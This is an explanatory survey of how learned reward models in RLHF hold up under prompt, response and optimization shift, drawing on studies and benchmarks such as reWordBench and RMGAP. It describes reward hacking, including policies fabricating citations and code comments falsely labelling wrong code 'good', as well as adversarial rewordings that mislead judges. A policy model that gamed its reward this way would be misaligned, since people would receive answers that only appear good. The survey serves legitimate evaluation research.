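# How well learned reward models hold up on inputs unlike their training data

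## How reward models are trained and how their inputs can shift

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people would like a language model's answer. Developers need one because qualities such as helpfulness and tact have no formula, and because nobody can read all the answers a training run produces. People judge a modest sample of answers, the network learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions then replace theirs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, and developers still use it. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, includes a round of reinforcement learning against a reward model that another group had trained and released.

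A reward model learns from one collection of questions and answers and then has to score others. How accurate its predictions remain depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data and on who or what chose them.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a person's choice between them. Comparisons are popular because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

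P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice, so pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

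The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2, and the added constant can change from prompt to prompt. This does no harm with a single reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant per prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy (the language model that writes the answers). But we can't tell from a 3 on one prompt and a 1 on another which answer is better. The constant also causes trouble when several reward models are combined, since the lowest of five scores means little if each model has its own zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls every pair toward a common zero.

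### Putting the score to use

The way to use a reward model that takes the least compute is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This does not change the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning instead updates the weights over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Either way, the resulting answers follow a different distribution from the starting policy's. Researchers measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new policy's answers. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and a value of zero means the distribution hasn't changed.

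For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy can be estimated as log n − (n−1)/n. This gives about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of samples. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when each answer is so improbable that n samples almost never repeat one, as is usually the case for long free-form text. For one-word answers, it overstates how far selection has moved the policy.

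In reinforcement learning the distance enters the objective directly. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π₀ the starting policy, and β the price of moving away from it. The exact solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities again sum to one. The exponential makes this a strong lever. At β = 0.1, a lead of one point makes an answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to its rival as it was before, and it makes no difference whether the point reflects merit or a mistake by the reward model.

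Rafailov and colleagues give the usual justification for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety. Eisenstein and colleagues are more guarded, because the penalty keeps the policy near its own starting point, while the comparisons used to train the reward model often come from another model's answers. Staying near the starting point therefore may not keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also discourages good changes to the policy as much as bad ones.

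### Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

Developers most often build a reward model by replacing the next-word prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a small linear layer, called the scoring head, that turns the network's final internal state into one number. A model built this way is called an explicit reward model.

Rearranging the solution above gives an implicit reward model. If the optimal policy is the old one reweighted by exp(r/β), then the reward equals β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus the undetermined constant, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the log ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The trained policy also serves as a reward model, and an answer's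 score is how much more probable training has made it.

The choice between the two designs affects how well scores carry over to new inputs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The implicit ones were less robust to paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers attribute the weakness to the implicit models' dependence on specific wording. Raising the probability of one sentence need not raise the probability of another with the same meaning, whereas a scoring head works on an internal state that the two sentences may largely share.

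A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and two answers and writes a verdict, often after some paragraphs of reasoning. (Surveys such as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) call the other two kinds "discriminative".) Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, so the model usually compares the answer with a reference answer, and the score is the probability of the word that declares it the winner. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that this works badly when the model reasons first, because by the end of the reasoning the probability is often close to 0 or 1, and a narrow win looks the same as a decisive one. They instead sample a group of answers and score each by how many of the others it beats.

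It is less clear whether generative models judge better in the first place. Wang and colleagues compared generative and ordinary models using the same base model and data. The generative version was much better at ranking answers, but lost most of its lead when reinforcement learning used its probabilities as scores. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that generative models tend to trail ordinary ones on reward-model benchmarks. Both can be true because Lambert is describing the models available, while Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on data that included people's written reasons.

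### Accuracy and calibration

The standard test of these models is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons held back from training in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Ties count as half. Random guessing scores 50%, and even a model that always predicted the majority's preference would score below 100% because people disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, calls this figure the "win rate", a term other papers use for how often one policy's answers beat another's.

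Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a reward model is in its predictions. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each pair of scores into a probability, so we can also check whether those probabilities match how often the model is right. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error extends this to a whole test set. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, typically ten, and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If a model is 90% confident on 100 pairs and gets 70 right, and is 60% confident on another 300 and gets 180 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

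One of the two measures can change greatly while the other stays the same. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy and every best-of-n choice unchanged, but it raises the 73% prediction from earlier to 99.995%. In the reinforcement learning objective, it is equivalent to cutting β to a tenth of its value, so a reward model whose scores are too large weakens the penalty meant to limit the effect of its errors.

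### Shifts in prompts, in answers, and from optimization

A reward model scores a prompt together with an answer, and either part can differ from the training data. Prompt shift means the questions are new, as when a model trained on comparisons of summaries has to score responses to requests for code. Response shift means new kinds of answers to familiar questions, for instance because a different language model wrote them. To measure the two separately, LeVine and colleagues translated only the prompts of a test set into French, Spanish and German, then only the answers, then both.

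Optimization causes a third shift. Formally it is a response shift, since the questions stay the same and the answers change, but the direction of change now depends on the reward model's own scores. Unlike a translator, who has no particular tendency to produce sentences that the reward model overrates, a policy in training moves toward whatever scores highly, including overrated answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, report that high scores typically go with real quality early in training. Later the policy reaches kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Reward hacking means scoring highly through such errors without doing what people wanted.

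In practice, the shifts occur together. *Rufus-Air* used prompts from HH-RLHF, an early public collection of human comparisons, and an outside reward model to score the policy's own answers, with a penalty on length. When it used the full set of prompts, other abilities declined, most visibly coding. The cause could be an unrepresentative set of prompts or a reward model scoring unfamiliar answers, and the result does not show which. *Rufus-Air* also tracked the reward-model score on a second set of prompts during training. A rising score on that set is evidence that the policy's higher scores carry over to new prompts, but it does not show whether people would agree with the scores.

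Held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide when the new inputs resemble the old ones, although, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a high average can hide systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. It is a poor guide for the third shift because it reflects the learned score's errors, meaning its differences from true quality, on typical answers from the original source. After optimization, as Liu and colleagues stress, the errors that matter are those on the answers the optimizer selects.

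A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still fail when outputs are optimized against it. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a fabricated citation, people dislike these citations, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. A held-out set of 2,000 comparisons will include about four of them. If the model gets all four pairs wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, well within sampling noise. Best-of-16 sampling returns a fabricated citation 1.6% of the time, which a developer might also miss, but best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could fabricate a citation in every answer, with a KL divergence from the original policy of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, this change improves the training objective if it raises the average reward by more than about 0.7 points.

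Selection can also find less extreme errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. The top-scoring answer is likewise apt to be overrated, though it may still be good. If quality and error were independent and followed the same bell curve, half of the winner's lead would be real and half would be error, and true quality would keep rising with n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a bounded measure of quality, the average either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. A rise followed by a fall is overoptimization. The pattern depends on how score and quality are related among the very highest-scoring answers, which are rare in an ordinary test set.

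Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ greatly in how they judge answers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size that differed only in the random seeds of their pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since several of the sixteen could be about equally good. But models from other pretraining runs also rated the chosen answers markedly lower than the model that had chosen them did, which is harder to dismiss.

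## Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, languages and sources of answers

The easiest way to find out how a reward model handles unfamiliar inputs is to train it on one collection of comparisons and test it on another. This doesn't require training a policy, and we can compare the model's accuracy on the new data with its accuracy on familiar data. Most of the tests below report pairwise accuracy, which should be judged by how far it is above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that falls from 70% to 60% has lost half of that margin.

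### Translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues' 2023 translation experiment is a convenient but dated baseline. They tested a single reward model, which the OpenAssistant project had built on DeBERTa, a network far smaller than most reward models in use today. Each prompt was a text to summarize, and each answer was a summary. The model's training data included English examples of this kind. The figures for machine-translated text are averages over French, Spanish and German.

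| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the source texts lowered the reward model's accuracy by two points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6 points, nearly a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy was no better when the text and summary were in the same foreign language, so the mismatch between an English text and a French summary probably didn't cause the larger drop. The experiment can't rule out that machine translation blurred the differences between some summaries, in which case even a perfect judge would have done worse.

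In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues instead damaged the English text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, with a probability they could raise step by step. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected. This robustness is worrying, because a model that can rank two summaries almost as well without the source text can hardly be checking the summaries against it.

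At low levels of damage to the words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. At high levels, confidence collapsed too, and calibration ended up better than on the original English. But the researchers admit that when most of the words are random, it is unclear whether the original preference still holds, which makes the improvement less reassuring. The translated text behaved like text with about 15% of its words disturbed, which is in the overconfident range. The researchers guess that DeBERTa's multilingual pretraining made the foreign text fairly familiar to the model.

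LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, with a method borrowed from image classification. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the energy score is

−log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))),

which is high when both answers get low rewards. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Chance is 50%. The detector reached 63.1% for translated prompts, 72.8% for translated answers and 77.1% when both were translated. Those figures are too low for a usable filter: at a threshold giving a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate was between 60% and 72%.

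Energy may be a poor sign of unfamiliarity in a reward model, because a high output means that the answer is good, not that the input resembles the training examples of some class, as it does in a classifier. Two poor English summaries will therefore have a high energy, just as unfamiliar inputs are meant to. The energy also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Adding 5 to both rewards lowers it by 5 without changing any preference. The method is least suited to detecting the errors that optimization exploits, because an answer that the reward model badly overrates has a high reward and so a low energy, and the detector would class it as familiar.

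### Explicit and implicit models on other people's data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and six public collections of comparisons, covering chat, web-based question answering and summaries. For each language model, they trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one, derived from a DPO-trained policy, on one collection at a time. They tested each reward model on the held-out part of its training collection and on the other five collections.

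The two designs performed about equally well on held-out data from the training source, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons. On the other collections, it won more than 90%. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit models' accuracy dropped by an average of 3% across five out-of-distribution settings, and by 7% at most. The difference was consistent but not large, and a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would not have seen it.

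Switching datasets changes the prompts, the answers and the people judging them all at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with the smallest model. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same group of annotators. To test response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset judged by GPT-4, and had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit model did better in both tests.

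The explicit reward model also gave better results in training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers, a reward model picks out better and worse ones, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. The starting policy, already trained with DPO, beat GPT-4 on 10.1% of the questions in a standard chat test, after a correction for length. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. These results come from a single small model, though, and the study leaves out code, reasoning and languages other than English.

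Razin and colleagues filled part of that gap a year later, with results that partly disagree with the earlier findings. Their full table of accuracies, averaged over six language models, shows more variation than the general conclusion suggests.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out part | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
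| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out part | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Both studies found that explicit models do better when the questions stay the same and the wording of the answers changes. Their results differ on new subjects. Lin and colleagues found explicit models ahead on nearly every unfamiliar collection, but in the later study the implicit models trained on chat led by ten points on mathematics and code. The choice of subjects may explain this, since none of the earlier study's collections focused on mathematics or code. The training settings also differed. It is too early to say that one design generalizes better to new subjects.

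In the last row, both kinds of model were right 97% of the time on mathematics but performed at about chance level on chat and code. A reward model trained on a narrow dataset can score almost perfectly on held-out examples and still learn almost nothing about human preferences that applies elsewhere.

### Why implicit models depend on wording

Razin and colleagues support their explanation with a calculation. Take one training step on a comparison with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻. To keep the algebra simple, hold the network's internal states h fixed, so that only the final layer learns. In an explicit model, the score of some other answer z then changes by

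Δr(z) = c · ⟨h(z), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩,

where c is a positive number and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The words of z enter only through its internal state. If a paraphrase of the chosen answer has a similar internal state, its score rises too.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over all pairs of tokens (words and word fragments), one from z and one from the training answer. Each term contains a similar inner product, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are identical, but tends to be negative when they differ and either could have replaced the other, as with synonyms. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

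In the extreme case, every training answer is a single token. The loss depends on log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), in which the normalizing terms cancel, so each step changes only the output weights of those two tokens. If two tokens never appear in training, their weights don't change and their implicit rewards remain equal. Any comparison between them is then a tie, and accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50% however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the internal states separate good answers from bad.

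Real answers are longer and real training changes the internal states, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction experimentally. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and they wrote four answers that agree, labeled as preferred, and four that disagree. Both kinds of model learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%. The implicit models therefore had the preference backwards for nearly every paraphrase. This fits the negative coefficients better than random guessing, which would score about 50%.

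They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. In the test, models judged whether a list of points traces a closed route through a network that visits each point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but produced no correct routes, so a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. The researchers don't think dependence on wording is the full explanation either, because it doesn't account for implicit models doing better on mathematics and code.

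### Transfer between collections of preferences

These drops in accuracy are hard to interpret because some collections are harder than others. Their answers may be close in quality, or the people judging them may have often disagreed. In the table above, the implicit models trained on chat were more accurate on mathematics and code than on their own held-out data, but this doesn't show that they understood code better than chat. To measure how much accuracy a model has lost on a new collection, we need to compare it with a model trained on that collection.

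Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They mainly study weak-to-strong training, which simulates a future in which AI systems are more capable than the people supervising them. A small reward model learns from the original labels and then labels further comparisons, and a larger model (the student) learns only from those new labels. For reference, they also trained the larger model directly on original labels. They used three collections about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with models from the Llama and Qwen families. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on original labels, with each model's training collection in bold.

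| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | **72.6%** | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | **79.3%** | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | **77.3%** |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | **89.3%** | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | **91.1%** |

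The columns, which compare different models on the same test, are more informative than the rows. A model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while a model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own data scores 72.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the HelpSteer3 model achieves about half of the attainable improvement. On the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness test, the model trained on RAIL beats the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Training on Anthropic Harmless prepares a model well for PKU-SafeRLHF, but the reverse isn't true. A single figure for out-of-distribution accuracy therefore depends heavily on which pair of datasets the researchers chose.

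Students trained in the plain way came within 1.0 point of the yardstick on average on their own collections, but on other collections they fell 6.4 points short of a model trained there. Le and colleagues conclude that success on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere. For example, the Llama student beat its small teacher by 3.1 points on Anthropic Harmless but had no advantage over it on RAIL.

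Still, the paper's results are somewhat better than its title suggests. The plainly trained student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar collections. Of the 6.4-point loss, 5.2 points remain when the larger model learns from the original labels, so only about 1.2 points come from the weak teacher. Most of the loss comes from the ordinary difficulty of carrying preferences from one collection to another, which better labels from the same source would not remove.

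Some of that difficulty may come from differences between the datasets rather than from the reward model. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic Helpful's labels come from people choosing between two answers, HelpSteer3's from several annotators grading how much better one answer is, and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4 rating several qualities. If two groups of judges want different things, a model that has perfectly learned the first group's preferences will make errors when scored against the second's. Le and colleagues say their design can't separate this effect from the effects of changes in prompts and answers.

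They also propose adding a penalty during training when the student's internal states move away from those of the original pretrained model. This cut the teacher's part of the loss from 1.2 points to 0.2 and added about 14% to training time. One check used UltraFeedback questions with four candidate answers each, so guessing would find the best answer 25% of the time. A model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best answer in 48.9% of cases with the penalty and 45.2% without it. Even a student trained in the ordinary way on UltraFeedback itself reached only 53.6%.

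### When the best answer depends on the request

In the tests so far, one answer counts as better, and the reward model has to pick it on unfamiliar inputs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies what the user wants. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four requests, each suited to only one of the answers. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, chatty one suits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

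Each of the four answers is the right one exactly once, so a reward model that ignored the request and always ranked the answers in the same order would do no better than chance, getting 50% of the pairs right and picking the best of four 25% of the time. The DeBERTa model of 2023 could rank summaries without much help from the prompt, but ranking answers that way would give it no advantage on this test.

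Among 24 models, the highest accuracy on pairs was 70.0%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters. The highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%, from a general language model with 235 billion parameters that Zhou and Li asked to rank all four answers at once. The Skywork model scored 49.16%. These are current models, so the weakness isn't limited to the small systems of 2023. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so 49% is well above chance, and it isn't evidence of a separate failure from the 70%. To pick the right answer, a model has to rank it above three others, and if those three comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on each would give only 34%.

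Explicit models again did better than implicit ones. Tulu 3, an openly documented language model, comes with both a reward model and a DPO-trained policy of the same size. The reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the policy 55.4%. A 7-billion-parameter language model that graded each answer separately scored 43.8% on pairs, which is worse than a fixed preference would score. A likely reason is that it often gave two answers the same grade, which *RMGAP* counts as an error.

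Each request also comes in two paraphrased versions, and Zhou and Li measured how often a model ranked all four answers identically for all three. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time, since there are 24 possible orders. The Skywork model's rankings matched 58% of the time, and the large language model's only 16%, although it was slightly better at picking the winner. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges answers well, because a model that ignored the request entirely would score 100%. The two DPO-trained policies in the test ranked the answers identically 56% and 59% of the time but got only about 55% of pairs right, so some of their consistency may come from ignoring the request.

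Language models wrote all the requests and answers. A model composed each request for one particular answer, which counts as the correct one. Two other models screened the results, and the researchers inspected a fifth of them by hand. People's real requests are probably vaguer. The test also covers only English and matters of style, so it provides little evidence about whether reward models recognize, for example, a correct argument in an unfamiliar field.

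### Keeping the scores from spreading

Training a reward model on answers from a wide range of language models is not enough to protect it when the answers change more than the prompts, as Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 language models, and tested them on new prompts, on answers from four other language models, and on both at once. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment throughout.

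Kendall's τ, used here to measure agreement with ArmoRM, is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. An ordinary reward model trained on answers from 17 sources reached 0.705 on new prompts with answers from those same sources, but 0.587 on new prompts with answers from four new sources. Leaving ties aside, it ordered about 85% of pairs the way ArmoRM did in the first case and 79% in the second.

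Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the internal states. An explicit reward model's score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where w is the scoring head, h the internal state and ψ the angle between them. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls a little further when the lead of the chosen answer grows. In their experiments the length of w stayed close to 1, so the internal states did the growing, and their lengths became more and more spread out. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the typical length also changed between familiar and unfamiliar data, which shifts the scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

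Hong and colleagues' remedy adds λ times the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss. Because batches are random samples, their averages can all stay near zero only if r(chosen) + r(rejected) doesn't vary much from prompt to prompt, even though a single batch with scores of +10 and −10 also averages zero. Eisenstein and colleagues penalized the same sum to give their reward models a common zero. With their penalty, Hong and colleagues found less spread in the internal states, and the closest agreement with ArmoRM of all the methods they tried, in all four of their test conditions.

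Results from the other methods partly support the explanation that spread in the scores is harmful. A loss that pushes scores further apart did worse than ordinary training, and one that stops rewarding score gaps beyond a fixed margin sometimes did better. But dividing out the size of the scores did worse everywhere, so the size must carry some information about quality, and less spread is not always better.

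The gain on an outside benchmark is more mixed than the paper's summary implies. RM-Bench sorts pairs of answers into easy, normal and hard. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest penalty tested raised accuracy on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7% (guessing would score 50%). It lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The penalty may still be worthwhile. A policy trained with the penalized reward model gave answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on a standard chat test than one trained with the unpenalized model.

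### Answers that no test set contains yet

In all these studies, the answers were written before the reward model under test scored any of them. *RMGAP* varies the request, and the others vary the language, the subject or the source of the answers, but none of the answers were produced to score highly with that particular model. Lin and colleagues come closest, because one of their two Llama 3 versions had already gone through several rounds of preference training, though not against the reward models they were testing.

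Developers cannot collect an optimized policy's answers in advance, because those answers depend on the reward model and on how hard the policy optimizes against it. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises developers to measure held-out accuracy, but also to inspect the answers that receive extreme rewards during training and to watch for disagreement between human and automated judges.

Researchers can come closer without training a policy by deliberately altering the test answers. *reWordBench* (2025), for example, rewrites inputs in ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, and other tests search for answers that a given reward model overrates. A higher score on a fixed benchmark also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhou and Li leave open whether higher scores on their own test lead to better policies, and answering that requires experiments that train policies and compare the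 results.

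## Tests that reword answers or search for misleading ones

Rewording an answer while keeping its content shows how much its score depends on phrasing and layout. Another test searches for answers that a particular reward model scores wrongly, to look for its worst errors. This test is closer to optimization than rewording is, because the reward model's scores guide the search.

### What rewording does to a ranking

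*reWordBench* starts from RewardBench, a popular benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. It applies 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Nine are artificial templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Ten imitate changes that occur in practice, including typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The other nine each target a single subject, and several are designed to mislead the reward model. Most transformations alter both answers in the same way, so although added quotation marks may make each answer slightly worse, the ranking should stay the same.

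The researchers tested ten models from the top of RewardBench's rankings in December 2024, seven explicit and three generative. The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after some of the changes for one explicit model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and one generative model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B.

| Change | Kind | Explicit, 8B | Generative, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | Template | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
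| Better answer pasted into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Template | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
| Prompt in a simple letter cipher | Template | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | Natural | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | Natural | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | Natural | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | Targeted | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
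| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | Targeted | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| Comment "bad" on correct code, "good" on wrong code | Targeted | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

With every transformation weighted equally, the explicit model loses about 9 points on the templates, 10 on the natural changes and 20 on the targeted ones, while the generative model loses about 6, 8 and 13. These averages combine harmless changes with very damaging ones. None of the ten models loses more than two points from quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation or a made-up username. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses similar changes to imitate the habits of real users, so ordinary untidy writing is probably not the main danger.

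Paraphrasing is the most informative of the natural changes, since a policy can easily phrase the same content in many ways. Some of the reversals may be justified, though, because a paraphrase can accidentally fix the flaw that made one answer worse. Llama 3 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. The look-alike letters do more damage, but few people would type them. They count as natural because software that reads scanned text can produce them.

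In the two rows about code comments, accuracy does not fall when both programs carry the same comment, but it collapses when the comments favor the wrong program. The models must therefore be relying on claims in an answer about its own quality. A policy in training could learn to add such claims.

Models with similar benchmark scores also had very different weaknesses. One safety transformation, which puts the user's request inside a long role-play scenario, cut a 70-billion-parameter generative model's accuracy from 91% to 8% but raised an 8-billion-parameter one's from 91% to 96%. The explicit model with the highest original accuracy no longer led the other explicit models under 18 of the 28 transformations.

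### A pair that flips when the format changes

In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct answer has its result in a box and the wrong answer has it under the heading "Answer". In one pair, for example, the correct answer derives an angle of 76° in a triangle, and the wrong one gives 90°. A reward model could get this pair and all the others right just by favoring the boxed result. *reWordBench* swaps the two formats and leaves the mathematics unchanged.

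Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct result and 1.5 points for a box (both numbers are invented). Originally the correct answer has the box and scores 2.5, while the wrong one scores 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct answer a 92% chance of being preferred. When the box moves to the wrong answer, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong one 1.5, and that chance falls to 38%. The ranking flips even though the model rewards correctness.

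The explicit model in the table fell from 95% to 73% on these problems, so swapping the formats reversed its ranking for at least a fifth of them. Across the models tested, removing the box from correct answers tended to lower their scores, and adding it to wrong answers tended to raise theirs. However, a 20-billion-parameter explicit model did not depend on the format, scoring 94% before the swap and 95% after.

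### Separating style from substance

*RM-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark built on this kind of comparison. Each question has a correct answer and one with a subtle error, and both come in plainer and more elaborate versions. In the easy pairs the correct answer is more elaborate, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is more elaborate. Of nearly 40 reward models tested, even the best did not reliably beat chance on the hard pairs. Implicit models did better than explicit ones, which adds to the conflicting evidence about how the two designs generalize.

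The design also helps explain why Hong and colleagues' penalty on the size of scores left overall accuracy on this benchmark unchanged even though it made the model rely less on style. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, and the penalty cut the gap in accuracy between them from about 41 points to 26.

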